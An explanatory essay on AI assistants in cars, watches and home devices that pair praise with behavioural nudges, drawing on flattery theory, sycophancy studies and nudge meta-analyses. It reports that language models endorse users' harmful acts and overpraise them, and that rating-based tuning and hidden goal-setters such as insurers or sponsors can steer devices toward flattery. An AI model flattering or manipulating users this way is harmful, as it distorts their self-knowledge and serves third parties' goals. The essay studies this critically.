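# Flattery and behavioural nudges by AI in cars, appliances and health devices

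## How household devices combine praise with a push

Many cars, home appliances and health devices now come with an AI assistant that comments on what the user does. The comments are often favourable, and a request often follows. For example, a watch's app congratulates its wearer on a week of good sleep and proposes an earlier bedtime, or a car's screen shows a high driving score beside a tip for raising it. Such messages combine praise, a favourable judgement of a person or their actions, with a push towards some behaviour. The goal-setter is the party that decides which behaviour the device promotes. It can be the user, an insurer, an employer, a utility, the manufacturer or an advertiser.

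Designers recommended both praising and nudging users well before language models could write the messages. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, listed 28 design principles for software meant to change attitudes or behaviour, including praise and suggestion. They included praise because it can make users "more open to persuasion", and their example is a phone app that texts teenagers when they reach an exercise goal.

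In an invented example, a driver plans a late trip, and the car's assistant plays this message: "You're one of our smoothest drivers. Skip tonight's late trip and keep your gold score." The example has three versions, each with a different explanation for the message.

- **Version A:** the driver had asked the car for help to avoid driving tired.
- **Version B:** the driver's insurer counts night driving against the driver.
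- **Version C:** the car adds that the driver has earned a rest at a certain café, whose owner is a sponsor.

The praise has the same wording in all three versions, but the driver sets the goal in version A, the insurer in version B and an advertiser in version C. A driver who heard only the message could not tell A from B. The praise is also unrelated to the request, since driving smoothly is no reason to stay at home tonight.

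### Five steps from behaviour to message

A device that combines praise with a push senses the user's behaviour and turns the readings into a score or judgement. It then compares the result with a target, writes a message, and measures the user's response to choose the next message.

Devices can collect data on much more than the task they were bought for. *Safety Score*, Tesla's guide to its driving score, lists braking, turning, following distance, speed, seat-belt use and the hour of driving among the things its cars measure. Google lists sleep, fitness, nutrition, location, local weather and medical records among the data its Health Coach can combine, if the user shares them. A speaker that Amazon (2026) put on sale in October has a camera and can recognise a box of cereal to help its owner reorder it.

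For the second step, Tesla publishes its arithmetic. The formula starts from 0.328 predicted collisions per million miles and multiplies that figure by a factor for each kind of risky driving. For late-night driving the factor is 1.030 raised to the power of the driver's late-night measure, so each extra point on that measure adds about 3% to the predicted collisions. A second formula turns the prediction into a score:

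Safety Score = 118.8 − 57.4 × predicted collisions

A driver with no recorded faults scores 100. If the same driver has a late-night measure of 10, the prediction rises to 0.441 and the score falls to about 93.5, even though the driver's braking and turning have not changed.

The goal-setter has the most influence over the part of the message that compares the user with a target. The target can be a perfect score, a daily step count, the user's own figure from last week or the average of similar people. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in Beijing dormitories that compared each student's electricity use with that of students of the same gender and level of education. Tesla's score also implies a target for when people drive, and the company explicitly advises drivers to plan their trips to avoid the hours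 between 11 PM and 4 AM. Without its compliment, the invented message would be very close to this advice.

The words can come from a template (a fixed sentence that may have gaps for a name or number) or from a language model, which writes a new sentence each time. Some products stop there and give every user the same advice, while others go on to the fifth step and adjust it.

Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, described that adjustment in full. They sent people one message a day for 28 days to get them walking more. In part of the study a contextual bandit chose the type of message. This is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a reward and shifts towards the options that have paid off. It had four types to choose from: a prompt to review one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of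 inactivity, and a comparison with other people. For each type *a* the algorithm predicted a rating:

predicted rating = *x*·β + γ(*a*)

Here *x* holds the person's answers that day, such as how confident they felt about exercising, β is the weight of those answers, and γ(*a*) is the general appeal of message type *a*. β and γ are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for them. Each day it draws one set of values at random from that range, sends the message type with the highest predicted rating, and narrows the range once the person has rated the message. Because the draw is random, types with few ratings so far still have a chance of being sent and rated.

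The equation adds the same term *x*·β to all four predictions, so the day's answers cannot change which type of message has the highest predicted rating. The algorithm learns which type people like in general, and any tailoring to the individual has to come from the wording. The reward was the person's rating of the message, from 1 to 5, rather than the number of steps they walked. A household device that learns this way will move towards messages people like, whether or not those messages change what people do.

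### What a language model changes

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A language-model assistant connects such a model to a device's data, settings and accounts, so the user can talk to the device in ordinary sentences. One example is Alexa+, Amazon's assistant for its speakers and screens. Amazon says Alexa+ has hundreds of millions of users.

A template gives everyone who reaches a target the same "well done", whereas a language model can praise each person aloud for what they specifically did, at a moment chosen for them and in new words each time. People seem to prefer the personalised messages. In a study by Song and colleagues, participants wrote a few lines about their day, which GPT-4 Turbo used to write each message. The 54 active participants rated its messages 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 on average, against 2.6 to 2.8 for templates. The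 researchers acknowledge that the templates were also much shorter, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for longer messages. It is unclear whether anyone became keener on exercise, because only 28 people completed the surveys before and after, and their answers moved in both directions.

The Beijing trial has better evidence on behaviour, because the electricity figures came from meters. Li and colleagues divided 233 students into three groups. The first received a weekly text report of their consumption, the second received the same report as an image, and the third received the image plus advice that a language model had written for each student. The advice proposed a specific change, fitted it into the student's routine and described the saving in everyday terms. Students in the third group used 0.56 kWh less per room per day than those who received the text report. The image alone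 made no clear difference. Hot-water use also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. Personalised advice can therefore reduce electricity use, at least over five weeks among student volunteers, but the trial did not test praise.

Timing can also be personal. In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model GPT-4 a running description of the road and the driver's eye movements, and let it decide when to speak. On 30 test scenes, its decisions agreed fairly well with those of three experienced drivers, though less well than the drivers agreed with one another.

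When messages vary endlessly, nobody can read them all in advance. A researcher in Beijing checked every personalised suggestion before it went out, which was feasible for 78 students over five weekly rounds (about 390 messages) but would not be for a product with millions of users. Outsiders do not see the messages afterwards either. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that watchdogs can examine an advertisement that everyone sees but not a sentence written for one person.

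Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 internet forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. People who received sycophantic replies trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. If that preference carries over to cars and watches, a device that chooses its messages by user ratings will drift towards flattery even if the manufacturer didn't plan it.

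A model can contradict a user and still praise them too much, so *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise separately from endorsement of what the user did. The paper counted praise as excessive when it went beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability deserved, and found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraising in 41.9% of responses about moral questions and 0.3% of those about chemistry. A car might overpraise less because its compliments can be checked against a driving score, much as a chemistry answer can be checked, but there is no similar check on remarks about how well somebody is coping with a bad month. This is a guess, since the tests used written conversations and no devices.

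### Who sets the goal

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa point out that computers have no intentions of their own, so the intention to persuade belongs to whoever creates, distributes or adopts the technology. For household devices, this means at least six kinds of people or organisations can set the goal. The insurer's row in the table below uses the Safety Coach app, which Volvo Cars is launching first in Sweden and Norway. The app shares driving data with insurers only if the driver separately agrees.

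| Goal-setter | Real device type | Behaviour it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Health-coaching app linked to a watch (Google) | The user's own sleep and fitness goals |
| Insurer | Car with a driving score that insurers can receive (Volvo Cars) | Gentler braking, acceleration and cornering |
| Employer | Fitness tracker from a workplace wellness programme | More exercise, better sleep |
| Utility | Smart thermostat in a scheme to cut peak demand | Less heating or cooling at busy hours |
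| Manufacturer | Car whose score favours the maker's own software (Tesla) | More miles with the software switched on |
| Advertiser | Smart display or speaker with sponsored suggestions | Buying the sponsor's product |

One device can serve several interests at once. Tesla sells insurance as well as cars, and it lowers a customer's premium as their Safety Score rises or as they make more use of FSD (Supervised), its self-driving software. The app's main score counts every mile with that software on as a perfect 100. A customer who scores 80 when driving and uses the software for half their miles therefore sees a 90 without driving any better. Complimenting the customer on that 90 would serve Tesla's interests as both insurer and carmaker, and perhaps the customer's too.

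The party setting an assistant's goals can also change while its voice stays the same. Lachman imagines a nurse who has told an employer's AI platform about poor sleep, burnout and money trouble after a divorce. The short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse, who may until then have thought of the assistant as a personal helper, asks it whether to take them. The nurse's disclosures would let the assistant argue either way.

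### How much of this researchers have studied

Every part of the practice exists, and most are easy to find. Makers of scoring devices advertise the praise. Google's *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, for example, describes a coach that "celebrates achievements to keep users motivated". Insurers give discounts for good scores, and advertisers pay for suggestions on home screens and speakers. Researchers have often measured how readily language models agree with users, but they have rarely measured the praise itself, as Vennemeyer and colleagues note. Studies of the full combination, in which a language-model assistant in a household device praises users while pushing them towards somebody else's goal, are rarer still, though two experiments come close.

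Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2022), in *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise?*, put 48 people in a mock living room with a speaker named Ida. Each person did four exercises: one with praise from Ida, one with suggestions to put in more effort, one with a fanfare and the announcement of a new level, and one with silence. The praise was scripted and timed, starting after eight seconds whatever the person was doing, but participants believed Ida was following their performance. Compared with silence, praise raised their average heart rate from 95 to 102 beats per minute and their rating of how motivating Ida was from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 5. They also did more repetitions (57 against 47) and kept going slightly longer, but both differences could be due to chance. Because praise and suggestions came during different exercises, the experiment did not test their combined effect.

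Xiang and colleagues did mix them. Their GPT-4 assistant used spoken risk warnings, advice and encouragement to try to keep drivers attentive in a simulated car that steered itself but might hand back control. A cartoon face on the screen looked happy when the driver was attentive. Across 36 drivers, the number of distracting tasks, such as reading a phone, fell from about 4.7 per five-minute stretch with ordinary spoken alerts to about 3.8 with the assistant. On the most dangerous stretch, however, the number was higher with the assistant, at 3.1 compared with 1.7. The study can't show how much the encouragement contributed to either change, because it wasn't tested separately from the assistant's other features. In both experiments the researchers chose the goal, exercise in one and safe driving in the other, and no insurer, employer or sponsor stood to gain from it.

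## Flattery, praise and accurate feedback

A compliment from a car or a watch can be a fair comment on what the user did, or a way to put the user in a good mood before a request. Because the wording may be the same in both cases, a definition of flattery has to depend on how the compliment came about.

### What makes praise flattery

About 1,900 years ago, the Greek writer Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*. He argued that self-love makes people easy to flatter, because they already think well of themselves and a flatterer only has to confirm it. He thought flattery harmed self-knowledge, since someone who hears only praise stays ignorant of their faults and cannot correct them.

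A skilled flatterer is as attentive as a friend, so Plutarch looked for differences that show over time. In Arthur Shilleto's translation, *How one may discern a flatterer from a friend*, the friend "praises only what is excellent". Friends are also frank about mistakes, and Plutarch compared the pain this causes to that of honey on a sore, which stings but cleans. His main test, in a later passage available in the Perseus digital library, is whether a service is meant "to give pleasure or help". He didn't think harshness proved friendship, though. Blame at the wrong moment also injures people and sends them back to flatterers.

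A sleep app that praised its user after good nights but gave no feedback after bad ones would fail Plutarch's test, even if all the praise were accurate.

Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, describe flattery as praise, usually excessive, that a speaker gives to win the listener's favour. Praise can be excessive because of the setting rather than the words. Listing a guest's degrees before a public lecture is an introduction, but listing them at a private dinner party is flattery. They also compare flattery with bribery. A gold coin keeps its value when used as a bribe, but a compliment loses its value when the speaker wants something. The speaker would have been just as ready to say it if it were false, so the listener learns nothing from it even when it is true.

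Flattery is praise given to please or influence a person, without regard to whether they deserve it. A simple test is whether the praise would have stopped or changed if the person had done badly, as deserved praise would.

Suppose a driver brakes hard twice this week, after four times last week. The car could respond in several ways.

| Message | Kind | What the message depends on |
|---|---|---|
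| "You braked hard twice, down from four times last week." | Neutral feedback | The measurement alone |
| "You halved your hard braking. Well done." | Deserved praise | A judgement that would change if the braking got worse |
| "You can get it down to zero next week." | Encouragement | The driver's prospects, so it could also follow a bad week |
| "You're a wonderful driver." | Flattery, if every driver hears it | The aim of pleasing the driver |

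Encouragement can also be dishonest, for example when the target is out of reach. The fault is then a false forecast rather than false praise.

### Hard cases

A car might praise a driver for driving smoothly and then suggest a rest at a sponsor's café. If it says this to everyone who comes near the café, the praise is flattery even when it happens to be true. But the software might first check the driving record and find something true to say to each person, so that each compliment depends on the facts. It might tell a rough driver, for example, that they are punctual or economical with fuel.

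Eylon and Heyd would still call this flattery, since nobody would have paid the compliment without hoping to gain from it. Under the definition above, it is deserved praise used to make a sale. It can still do harm, because the driver hears only the favourable facts, and only when there is something to sell, so true compliments can leave a false impression. Whether it is also manipulation is a separate question.

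False praise can also be kind, as when an app tells a stroke patient "Great session!" after they manage fewer exercises than the day before. In a footnote, Eylon and Heyd say that a knowingly false compliment may be tact or politeness when there is no ulterior motive. Under the wider definition above, the message is flattery because it is meant to please and the praise is undeserved. The wider definition suits devices better because people use a measuring device to find out how they are doing, and a kind falsehood misinforms them as much as a self-interested one. The motive matters more in deciding how much to blame the maker.

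The app could be tactful without saying anything false. For Eylon and Heyd, tact means leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment, so the app could skip the total and praise the patient for turning up. But if it did so every day, it would hide a decline that the patient and the doctor need to know about.

The machine itself is the hardest case. Eylon and Heyd argue that a flatterer wants something and speaks from need or inferiority, which is why a boss can compliment an employee but cannot normally flatter one. A car has no wants or social rank. One answer is that the designer is the flatterer. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, traced a computer's intentions back to people, as did Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa.

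This answer works well for templates, because somebody wrote the sentence and chose the rule for playing it. A designer who has it play when the score passes 90 ties the praise to performance, while one who has it play whenever the app opens is flattering everyone who opens it.

It works less well for a language model, which composes compliments that nobody wrote or approved. A company may have rewarded the model for high user ratings and got flattery as a by-product, without anyone intending the particular compliment. The test still applies, because it doesn't require the machine to have beliefs or motives. An engineer can feed the system records of good and bad driving, and if the praise barely changes, the system flatters. The company is responsible for choosing the reward and selling the result, though its fault may be closer to carelessness than to scheming. Eylon and Heyd note that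 a human flatterer who doesn't know their own reasons is just as unreliable as one who does.

The engineer's test has a weakness. With a lenient scoring formula, the praise could track the score perfectly and still be too generous.

### When feedback makes people worse

Accurate feedback is not always useful. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from earlier studies, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by a moderate 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

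They attribute this to attention. Feedback about the task helps people see what to correct, while feedback that draws their attention to themselves makes them think about how good they are or how they look to others, which takes effort away from the task. The results for praise fit this account. The average gain was 0.09 standard deviations when feedback included praise and 0.34 when it didn't. For feedback about change since the last attempt, the gain was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for feedback without it. Discouraging feedback lowered performance on average, much as Plutarch said of untimely blame.

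On these figures, telling a driver that they now brake hard less often should help more than calling them wonderful. The evidence is indirect, because the studies with praise may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kluger and DeNisi also didn't separate deserved praise from flattery, so the low figure for praise may apply to sincere compliments too.

### Flattery that people see through

According to Eylon and Heyd, flattery succeeds only if the listener takes it for an honest compliment. They allow for exceptions, such as a powerful man who sees through the flatterer but enjoys being important enough to flatter. Experiments suggest that flattery often works even on people who see through it, including when it comes from a computer.

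In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received sincere praise, some received flattery, which was praise they knew was unrelated to their work, and the rest received generic feedback. Compared with the generic group, the flattered people felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects.

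The experiment was small, with about 14 people for each kind of feedback, and all its reported results are feelings and ratings. Still, it is hard to explain them by the pleasure of being thought worth flattering, since the computer had not singled anybody out. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (2026), people who return a compliment build rapport even when the other person finds it somewhat strategic, because the effort to connect matters more than complete honesty. That explanation doesn't fit well either, since a computer that gives feedback regardless of the work makes no such effort.

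Later experiments found narrower effects. Lee (2008), in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer gave some people strictly factual comments and gave others praise as well. Flattery improved ratings of the computer, but only among women and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character. It made no such difference with synthetic speech. That result may not apply to today's talking cars, because synthetic speech in 2008 sounded far less human than current assistants do.

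In another experiment, reported in *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), a recorded human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery. But participants rated the computer with the human voice more highly and followed more of its suggestions. A natural voice may therefore make a device more persuasive whether or not it flatters.

Researchers disagree about why people respond to computers socially. People may be following social habits without thinking, or they may really be treating the machine as something like a person. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe the findings as mixed.

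Flattery can also have effects that people don't notice. In a study summarised by their Hong Kong university, HKUST (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a leaflet in which a department store effusively praised their fashion sense, with an obvious motive. Participants given only five seconds per question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people hold two attitudes at once: an automatic liking for the flatterer, and a considered judgement that corrects for the flattery without removing the liking.

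In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for a store that had flattered them and one for a store that had not. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Participants' discounting of the flattery seems to have faded while their liking for the store remained. The samples may have been small, since HKUST reports that one of the studies had 55 students. If household devices have the same effect, a user who dismisses a compliment may still be more receptive to a suggestion three days later.

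Chan and Sengupta also found that writing about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet partly protected participants from its flattery, reducing their automatic liking for the store. Plutarch had recommended nearly the opposite, a careful review of one's own faults, but both remedies reduce the need for a flatterer's praise.

### Language models that take the user's side

The experiments so far used fixed remarks. Language models can respond to what a person has said and done, and their responses express approval far more often than people's do. Cheng and colleagues found approval in 47% of the models' responses even when the statements described harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature.

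They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to test how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either approved or disapproved. The approving replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. Willingness to apologise or put things right fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

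Participants rated the replies that had this effect 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model with similar questions. There was no truly neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more apologetic.

The adviser's approval influenced participants' judgements of themselves, whether or not the reply had a warm, human-like tone and whether or not they believed a person had written it. Approval had more influence on participants who thought their adviser was objective. This could be a problem for devices, because a car that bases its comments on sensors and scores may well seem more objective than a chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues tested approval of things people had done, with no request attached. The closest equivalent would be a car that assures its driver that a risky overtaking manoeuvre was fine.

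An experiment by Yuan Sun of the University of Florida and Ting Wang of Stony Brook University gives a different picture of trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that ran on the older model GPT-4o. The chatbot always opened with a balanced overview. It then either shifted towards the user's opinion or stayed balanced, and it was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Participants' answers gave each version a score for authenticity, on a scale from 1 to 7:

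| Tone | Shifted to the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic, and users' trust rose or fell with authenticity. Sun and Wang suggest that users accept one friendly signal as natural but see two together as a strategy. One participant compared the chatbot that both complimented and agreed with him to a "yes man". Another, who had the neutral version, thought it agreed because he was making good points. Separately, compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with greater trust.

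The differences in authenticity were about half a point or less. The test of praise was also weak, because participants rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). The neutral version was also more formal, which could explain part of the result. Opinions about driverless cars did not change overall.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the chatbot in Florida changed its position in front of the user, whereas the approving replies in the imagined disputes showed no such change. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval raised trust in the model's integrity by less when the tone was warm, which fits the Florida result. Lower trust may not protect people, though. Participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced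 them just as much.

### Liking the flatterer and doing what it asks

A device that praises its user before making a request needs the user to comply, and users might be more likely to comply if they like the device. Behaviour Change's *Will flattery get you nowhere?* (2014), a short review by psychology students at the University of Warwick, found only a few studies on whether compliments make people comply. Those studies, including one by Grant, Fabrigar and Lim (2010), all found that people comply more with someone who has complimented them.

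Some of the clearest figures are for a milder kind of flattery, remembering a person's name. *Egotistic and self-presentation mechanisms*, a chapter in Dolinski's book on social influence, describes experiments by Howard, Gengler and Jain in which a professor offered students cookies for sale. When the professor had greeted students by name, 77% bought some, compared with 38% when he said he had forgotten their names. The gap remained, at 64% against 25%, when students could buy in another room without the professor seeing, which suggests that the effect was not only due to fear of refusing a professor who knew who they were.

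In a related experiment, the effect was strongest among students who had just failed at a task. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta found in their work on self-affirmation that people who already felt good about themselves responded less to flattery. If this holds for devices, praise would influence users most just after a bad night's sleep or a poor driving score.

Dolinski's own experiment tested whether pleasing people makes them more cooperative only if the same person then makes the request. A trainee teacher greeted pupils by name, and then either she or a colleague asked them to fill in a survey at home and return it quickly. Pupils returned it sooner only when the trainee who had used their name made the request. In a car or kitchen appliance, however, the same voice delivers the compliment and the request, whoever is behind the request. An insurer or advertiser that speaks through the device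 could therefore benefit from goodwill it would not get in its own name.

Praise can also work by giving people a description to live up to. Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance* reports Burger and Caldwell's (2003) finding that people were more likely to donate time after hearing that they were thoughtful and caring. The compliment matched the request. By the same logic, "you're a careful driver" should do more to keep a tired person at home than "you're a smooth driver".

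Other experiments found that praise increased liking but not compliance. In a Dutch experiment, participants solved a Sudoku puzzle, some received a compliment, and the experimenter then dropped some pens on the floor. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Need help?* reports that participants complimented on their performance liked the experimenter more but picked up fewer pens. The blog calls these findings preliminary and doesn't give the number of participants.

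Studies of computers have found the same split. In the 2008 trivia game, Lee found that flattery made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. In Paay and colleagues' exercise study, praise from the smart speaker also affected ratings more clearly than it affected repetitions. Help may be more effective than praise. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

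The studies differ in what they measured:

| Research | Source of the praise or approval | Liking or trust | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass, flattery experiment | Computer | Rose | No result reported |
| Lee, 2008 | Computer | Rose among women, with a cartoon character | Followed fewer suggestions |
| Chan and Sengupta at HKUST | Shop leaflet | Rose in quick answers | More chose the shop's coupon after three days |
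| Cheng and colleagues | Language model | Rose | Fewer apologised, though the model had asked for nothing |
| Sun and Wang | Language model | Depended on whether the model also agreed | No request to follow |
| Howard, Gengler and Jain | Professor using the student's name | Rose | More bought cookies |
| Leiden Psychology Blog | Experimenter | Rose | Gave less help |

In most of the experiments where compliance rose, a person asked for a small favour. In Lee's games, a computer offered an answer that might be wrong, and praise gave players a reason to wonder why they were being praised. Household devices do both. A suggestion to stop for coffee is like asking for a small favour, while advice about sleep or braking is more like an answer the user has to decide whether to believe.

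Suspicion also seems to take mental effort. Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, again found that people liked a flattering computer more but dismissed its answers more often. When participants had a second task, flattery no longer made them more likely to dismiss the answers. The same may be true of people who hear a compliment while driving or cooking.

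## Nudges, and what praise adds to them

People may follow a device's suggestion because they like the device or because of how it presents the choice. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the second idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

### What counts as a nudge

Options always have to be arranged in some way. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and a car's screen has to list some route at the top. Thaler and Sunstein call this arrangement choice architecture, which *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) describes as the structure of the decision context. A nudge is any part of that structure that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

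The car's invented message about tonight's late trip and the gold score is part of the choice architecture, because it appears while the driver is planning the trip and presents staying at home as a way to keep that score.

No one can tell from the wording whether the message predictably changes behaviour. To find out, the maker would have to show it to some drivers and not to others, then compare how many in each group stayed at home.

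The message also leaves the driver free to go. The driver would not be free if the system stopped the car from starting, and might not be if the message came back every minute until they gave up.

The condition about economic incentives separates the three versions. In version A, where the driver asked for help to avoid driving tired, the gold score is only a badge, so the message can be a nudge. In version B, suppose the late trip would cost the driver £15 of next month's insurance discount. The trip now has a price, as it would on a toll road, so the discount is an incentive. Such insurance programmes are not nudges under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, though people often call them that. If the driver stood to lose only a few pence, the message might still be a nudge, since the definition rules out only significant changes in incentives and sets no threshold. In version C, a suggestion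 to visit the sponsor's café can be a nudge, but a generous voucher would be an incentive.

An insurer can combine a financial incentive with a nudge. It could charge more for night driving and never mention it, or it could remind the driver of the charge just before departure. The timing and wording of the reminder are choice architecture, although the charge isn't. If drivers then stay at home more often, it takes a careful trial to tell whether the charge or the reminder was responsible.

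| What the car does about the late trip | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Shows how the risk of a collision changes through the night | Information |
| Proposes leaving at 7 AM unless the driver picks another time | Nudge (a default) |
| Takes £15 off next month's discount | Incentive |
| Refuses to start | Coercion |

Informing people is hard to separate from nudging them, because someone has to decide which facts to show and when. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) includes some ways of describing options among its nudges.

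Praise fits the definition of a nudge awkwardly. A compliment forbids nothing and has no price, so adding one never stops a message from being a nudge. But it does reward the user with approval for complying, and some drivers may care more about a gold badge than about £15. Because the definition mentions only economic incentives, a device can offer a strong social reward and still count as nudging.

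### Nudges that adapt to one person

A hypernudge is a nudge that software continually adjusts to the individual, using data about their behaviour. The legal scholar Karen Yeung explained the idea by contrasting speed humps with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle that crosses it, including ambulances. Google Maps also steers drivers without forcing them, but when a driver ignores a direction, it works out a new route from the car's position and live traffic.

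*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) describes three uses of the data. The software changes what the person sees in response to their behaviour, the company keeps the data and can reuse it elsewhere, and patterns across the whole population shape what each person sees next. If the driver ignores tonight's message, tomorrow's might come an hour earlier, or mention sleep instead of the score. The company also learns that this driver goes out late and doesn't respond to badges. If drivers elsewhere have responded well to a message about their families, this driver may get that one next.

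With a fixed default, every driver sees the same proposed departure time, so a journalist or regulator can check it, and a driver has to change it only once. An adaptive device can prompt the same driver again every night, and its maker can find out which prompts fail. The target can also change, so a driver who reaches the gold score at 90 may find next month that gold starts at 95.

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, and one algorithm can reach millions of people at once. She argues from how such systems work rather than from trials comparing them with fixed nudges. Some adaptive systems are much weaker. For example, Song and colleagues' algorithm for messages about walking could not tailor the type of message to the individual.

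### How much nudges change behaviour

Mertens and colleagues combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies, with over two million participants. They measured each effect as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. The average *d* was 0.45 in the first version of the paper and 0.43 in the corrected one. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average nudged person does more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Rearranging the options, for example by changing a default, worked better than describing them differently or reinforcing people's intentions.

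Published studies are not a fair sample of all studies, however. Suppose 20 teams each test a useless compliment on a few dozen drivers. By chance, some will find that it seems to help and others that it seems to do harm. If only the encouraging results reach a journal, readers will conclude that the compliment works. This is publication bias. It tends to leave a trace, because small studies give erratic results and need a large apparent effect to look convincing. Researchers can look for that trace by fitting a line through the studies:

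reported effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures the uncertainty in a study's estimate and is usually larger in small studies. Without publication bias, *b* should be close to zero. Mertens and colleagues found a *b* of 2.10, so a study with a standard error of 0.2 would typically report an effect 0.21 larger than one with a standard error of 0.1.

They considered the bias moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered it severe and estimated the average effect without it. They combined several models, giving the most weight to those that predicted the data best. Some of the models estimate how likely different results are to get published, and others use the relationship between effects and standard errors. The average *d* fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.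 When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.11, with weak evidence that the effect was real.

The estimates for different kinds of nudge are more useful for judging devices. The corrected average was 0.00 for nudges that inform people and 0.01 for nudges that support their intentions, and the evidence favoured no average effect for either. For nudges that rearrange the options, the average was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. A spoken compliment with a tip is more like information or a reminder than a default, so these figures are discouraging for makers of talking cars. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes a similar pattern in an earlier review of healthy eating, where making healthy food easier to reach did more than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

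The near-zero average is disputed. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) had also found an average of about zero, using a different correction. In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* argued that both corrections depend on the assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must be harmful as helpful. Yet 91% of the effects in the data are positive. This could be because many negative results went unpublished, as the corrections imply, but it is also possible that most nudges help slightly and a few help a lot. The data can't show which explanation is right.

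Replication Index also calculated the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction as 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 under the other. These averages would be positive even if nudges did no good overall, because any set of effects spread evenly around zero has a positive half. A manufacturer choosing a message doesn't know in advance whether it will fall in that half. A stronger objection is that the studies are too different to average. One of them found that cafeteria customers ate more when they got larger portions, which has little to do with compliments from a car.

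Another way to avoid publication bias is to study a set of trials that includes all the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. The data covered 126 trials and 23 million people, and excluded trials that used financial incentives. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

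This is probably the best guide to what a large company should expect from an ordinary nudge. The effect is small, but it could still be worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing to send.

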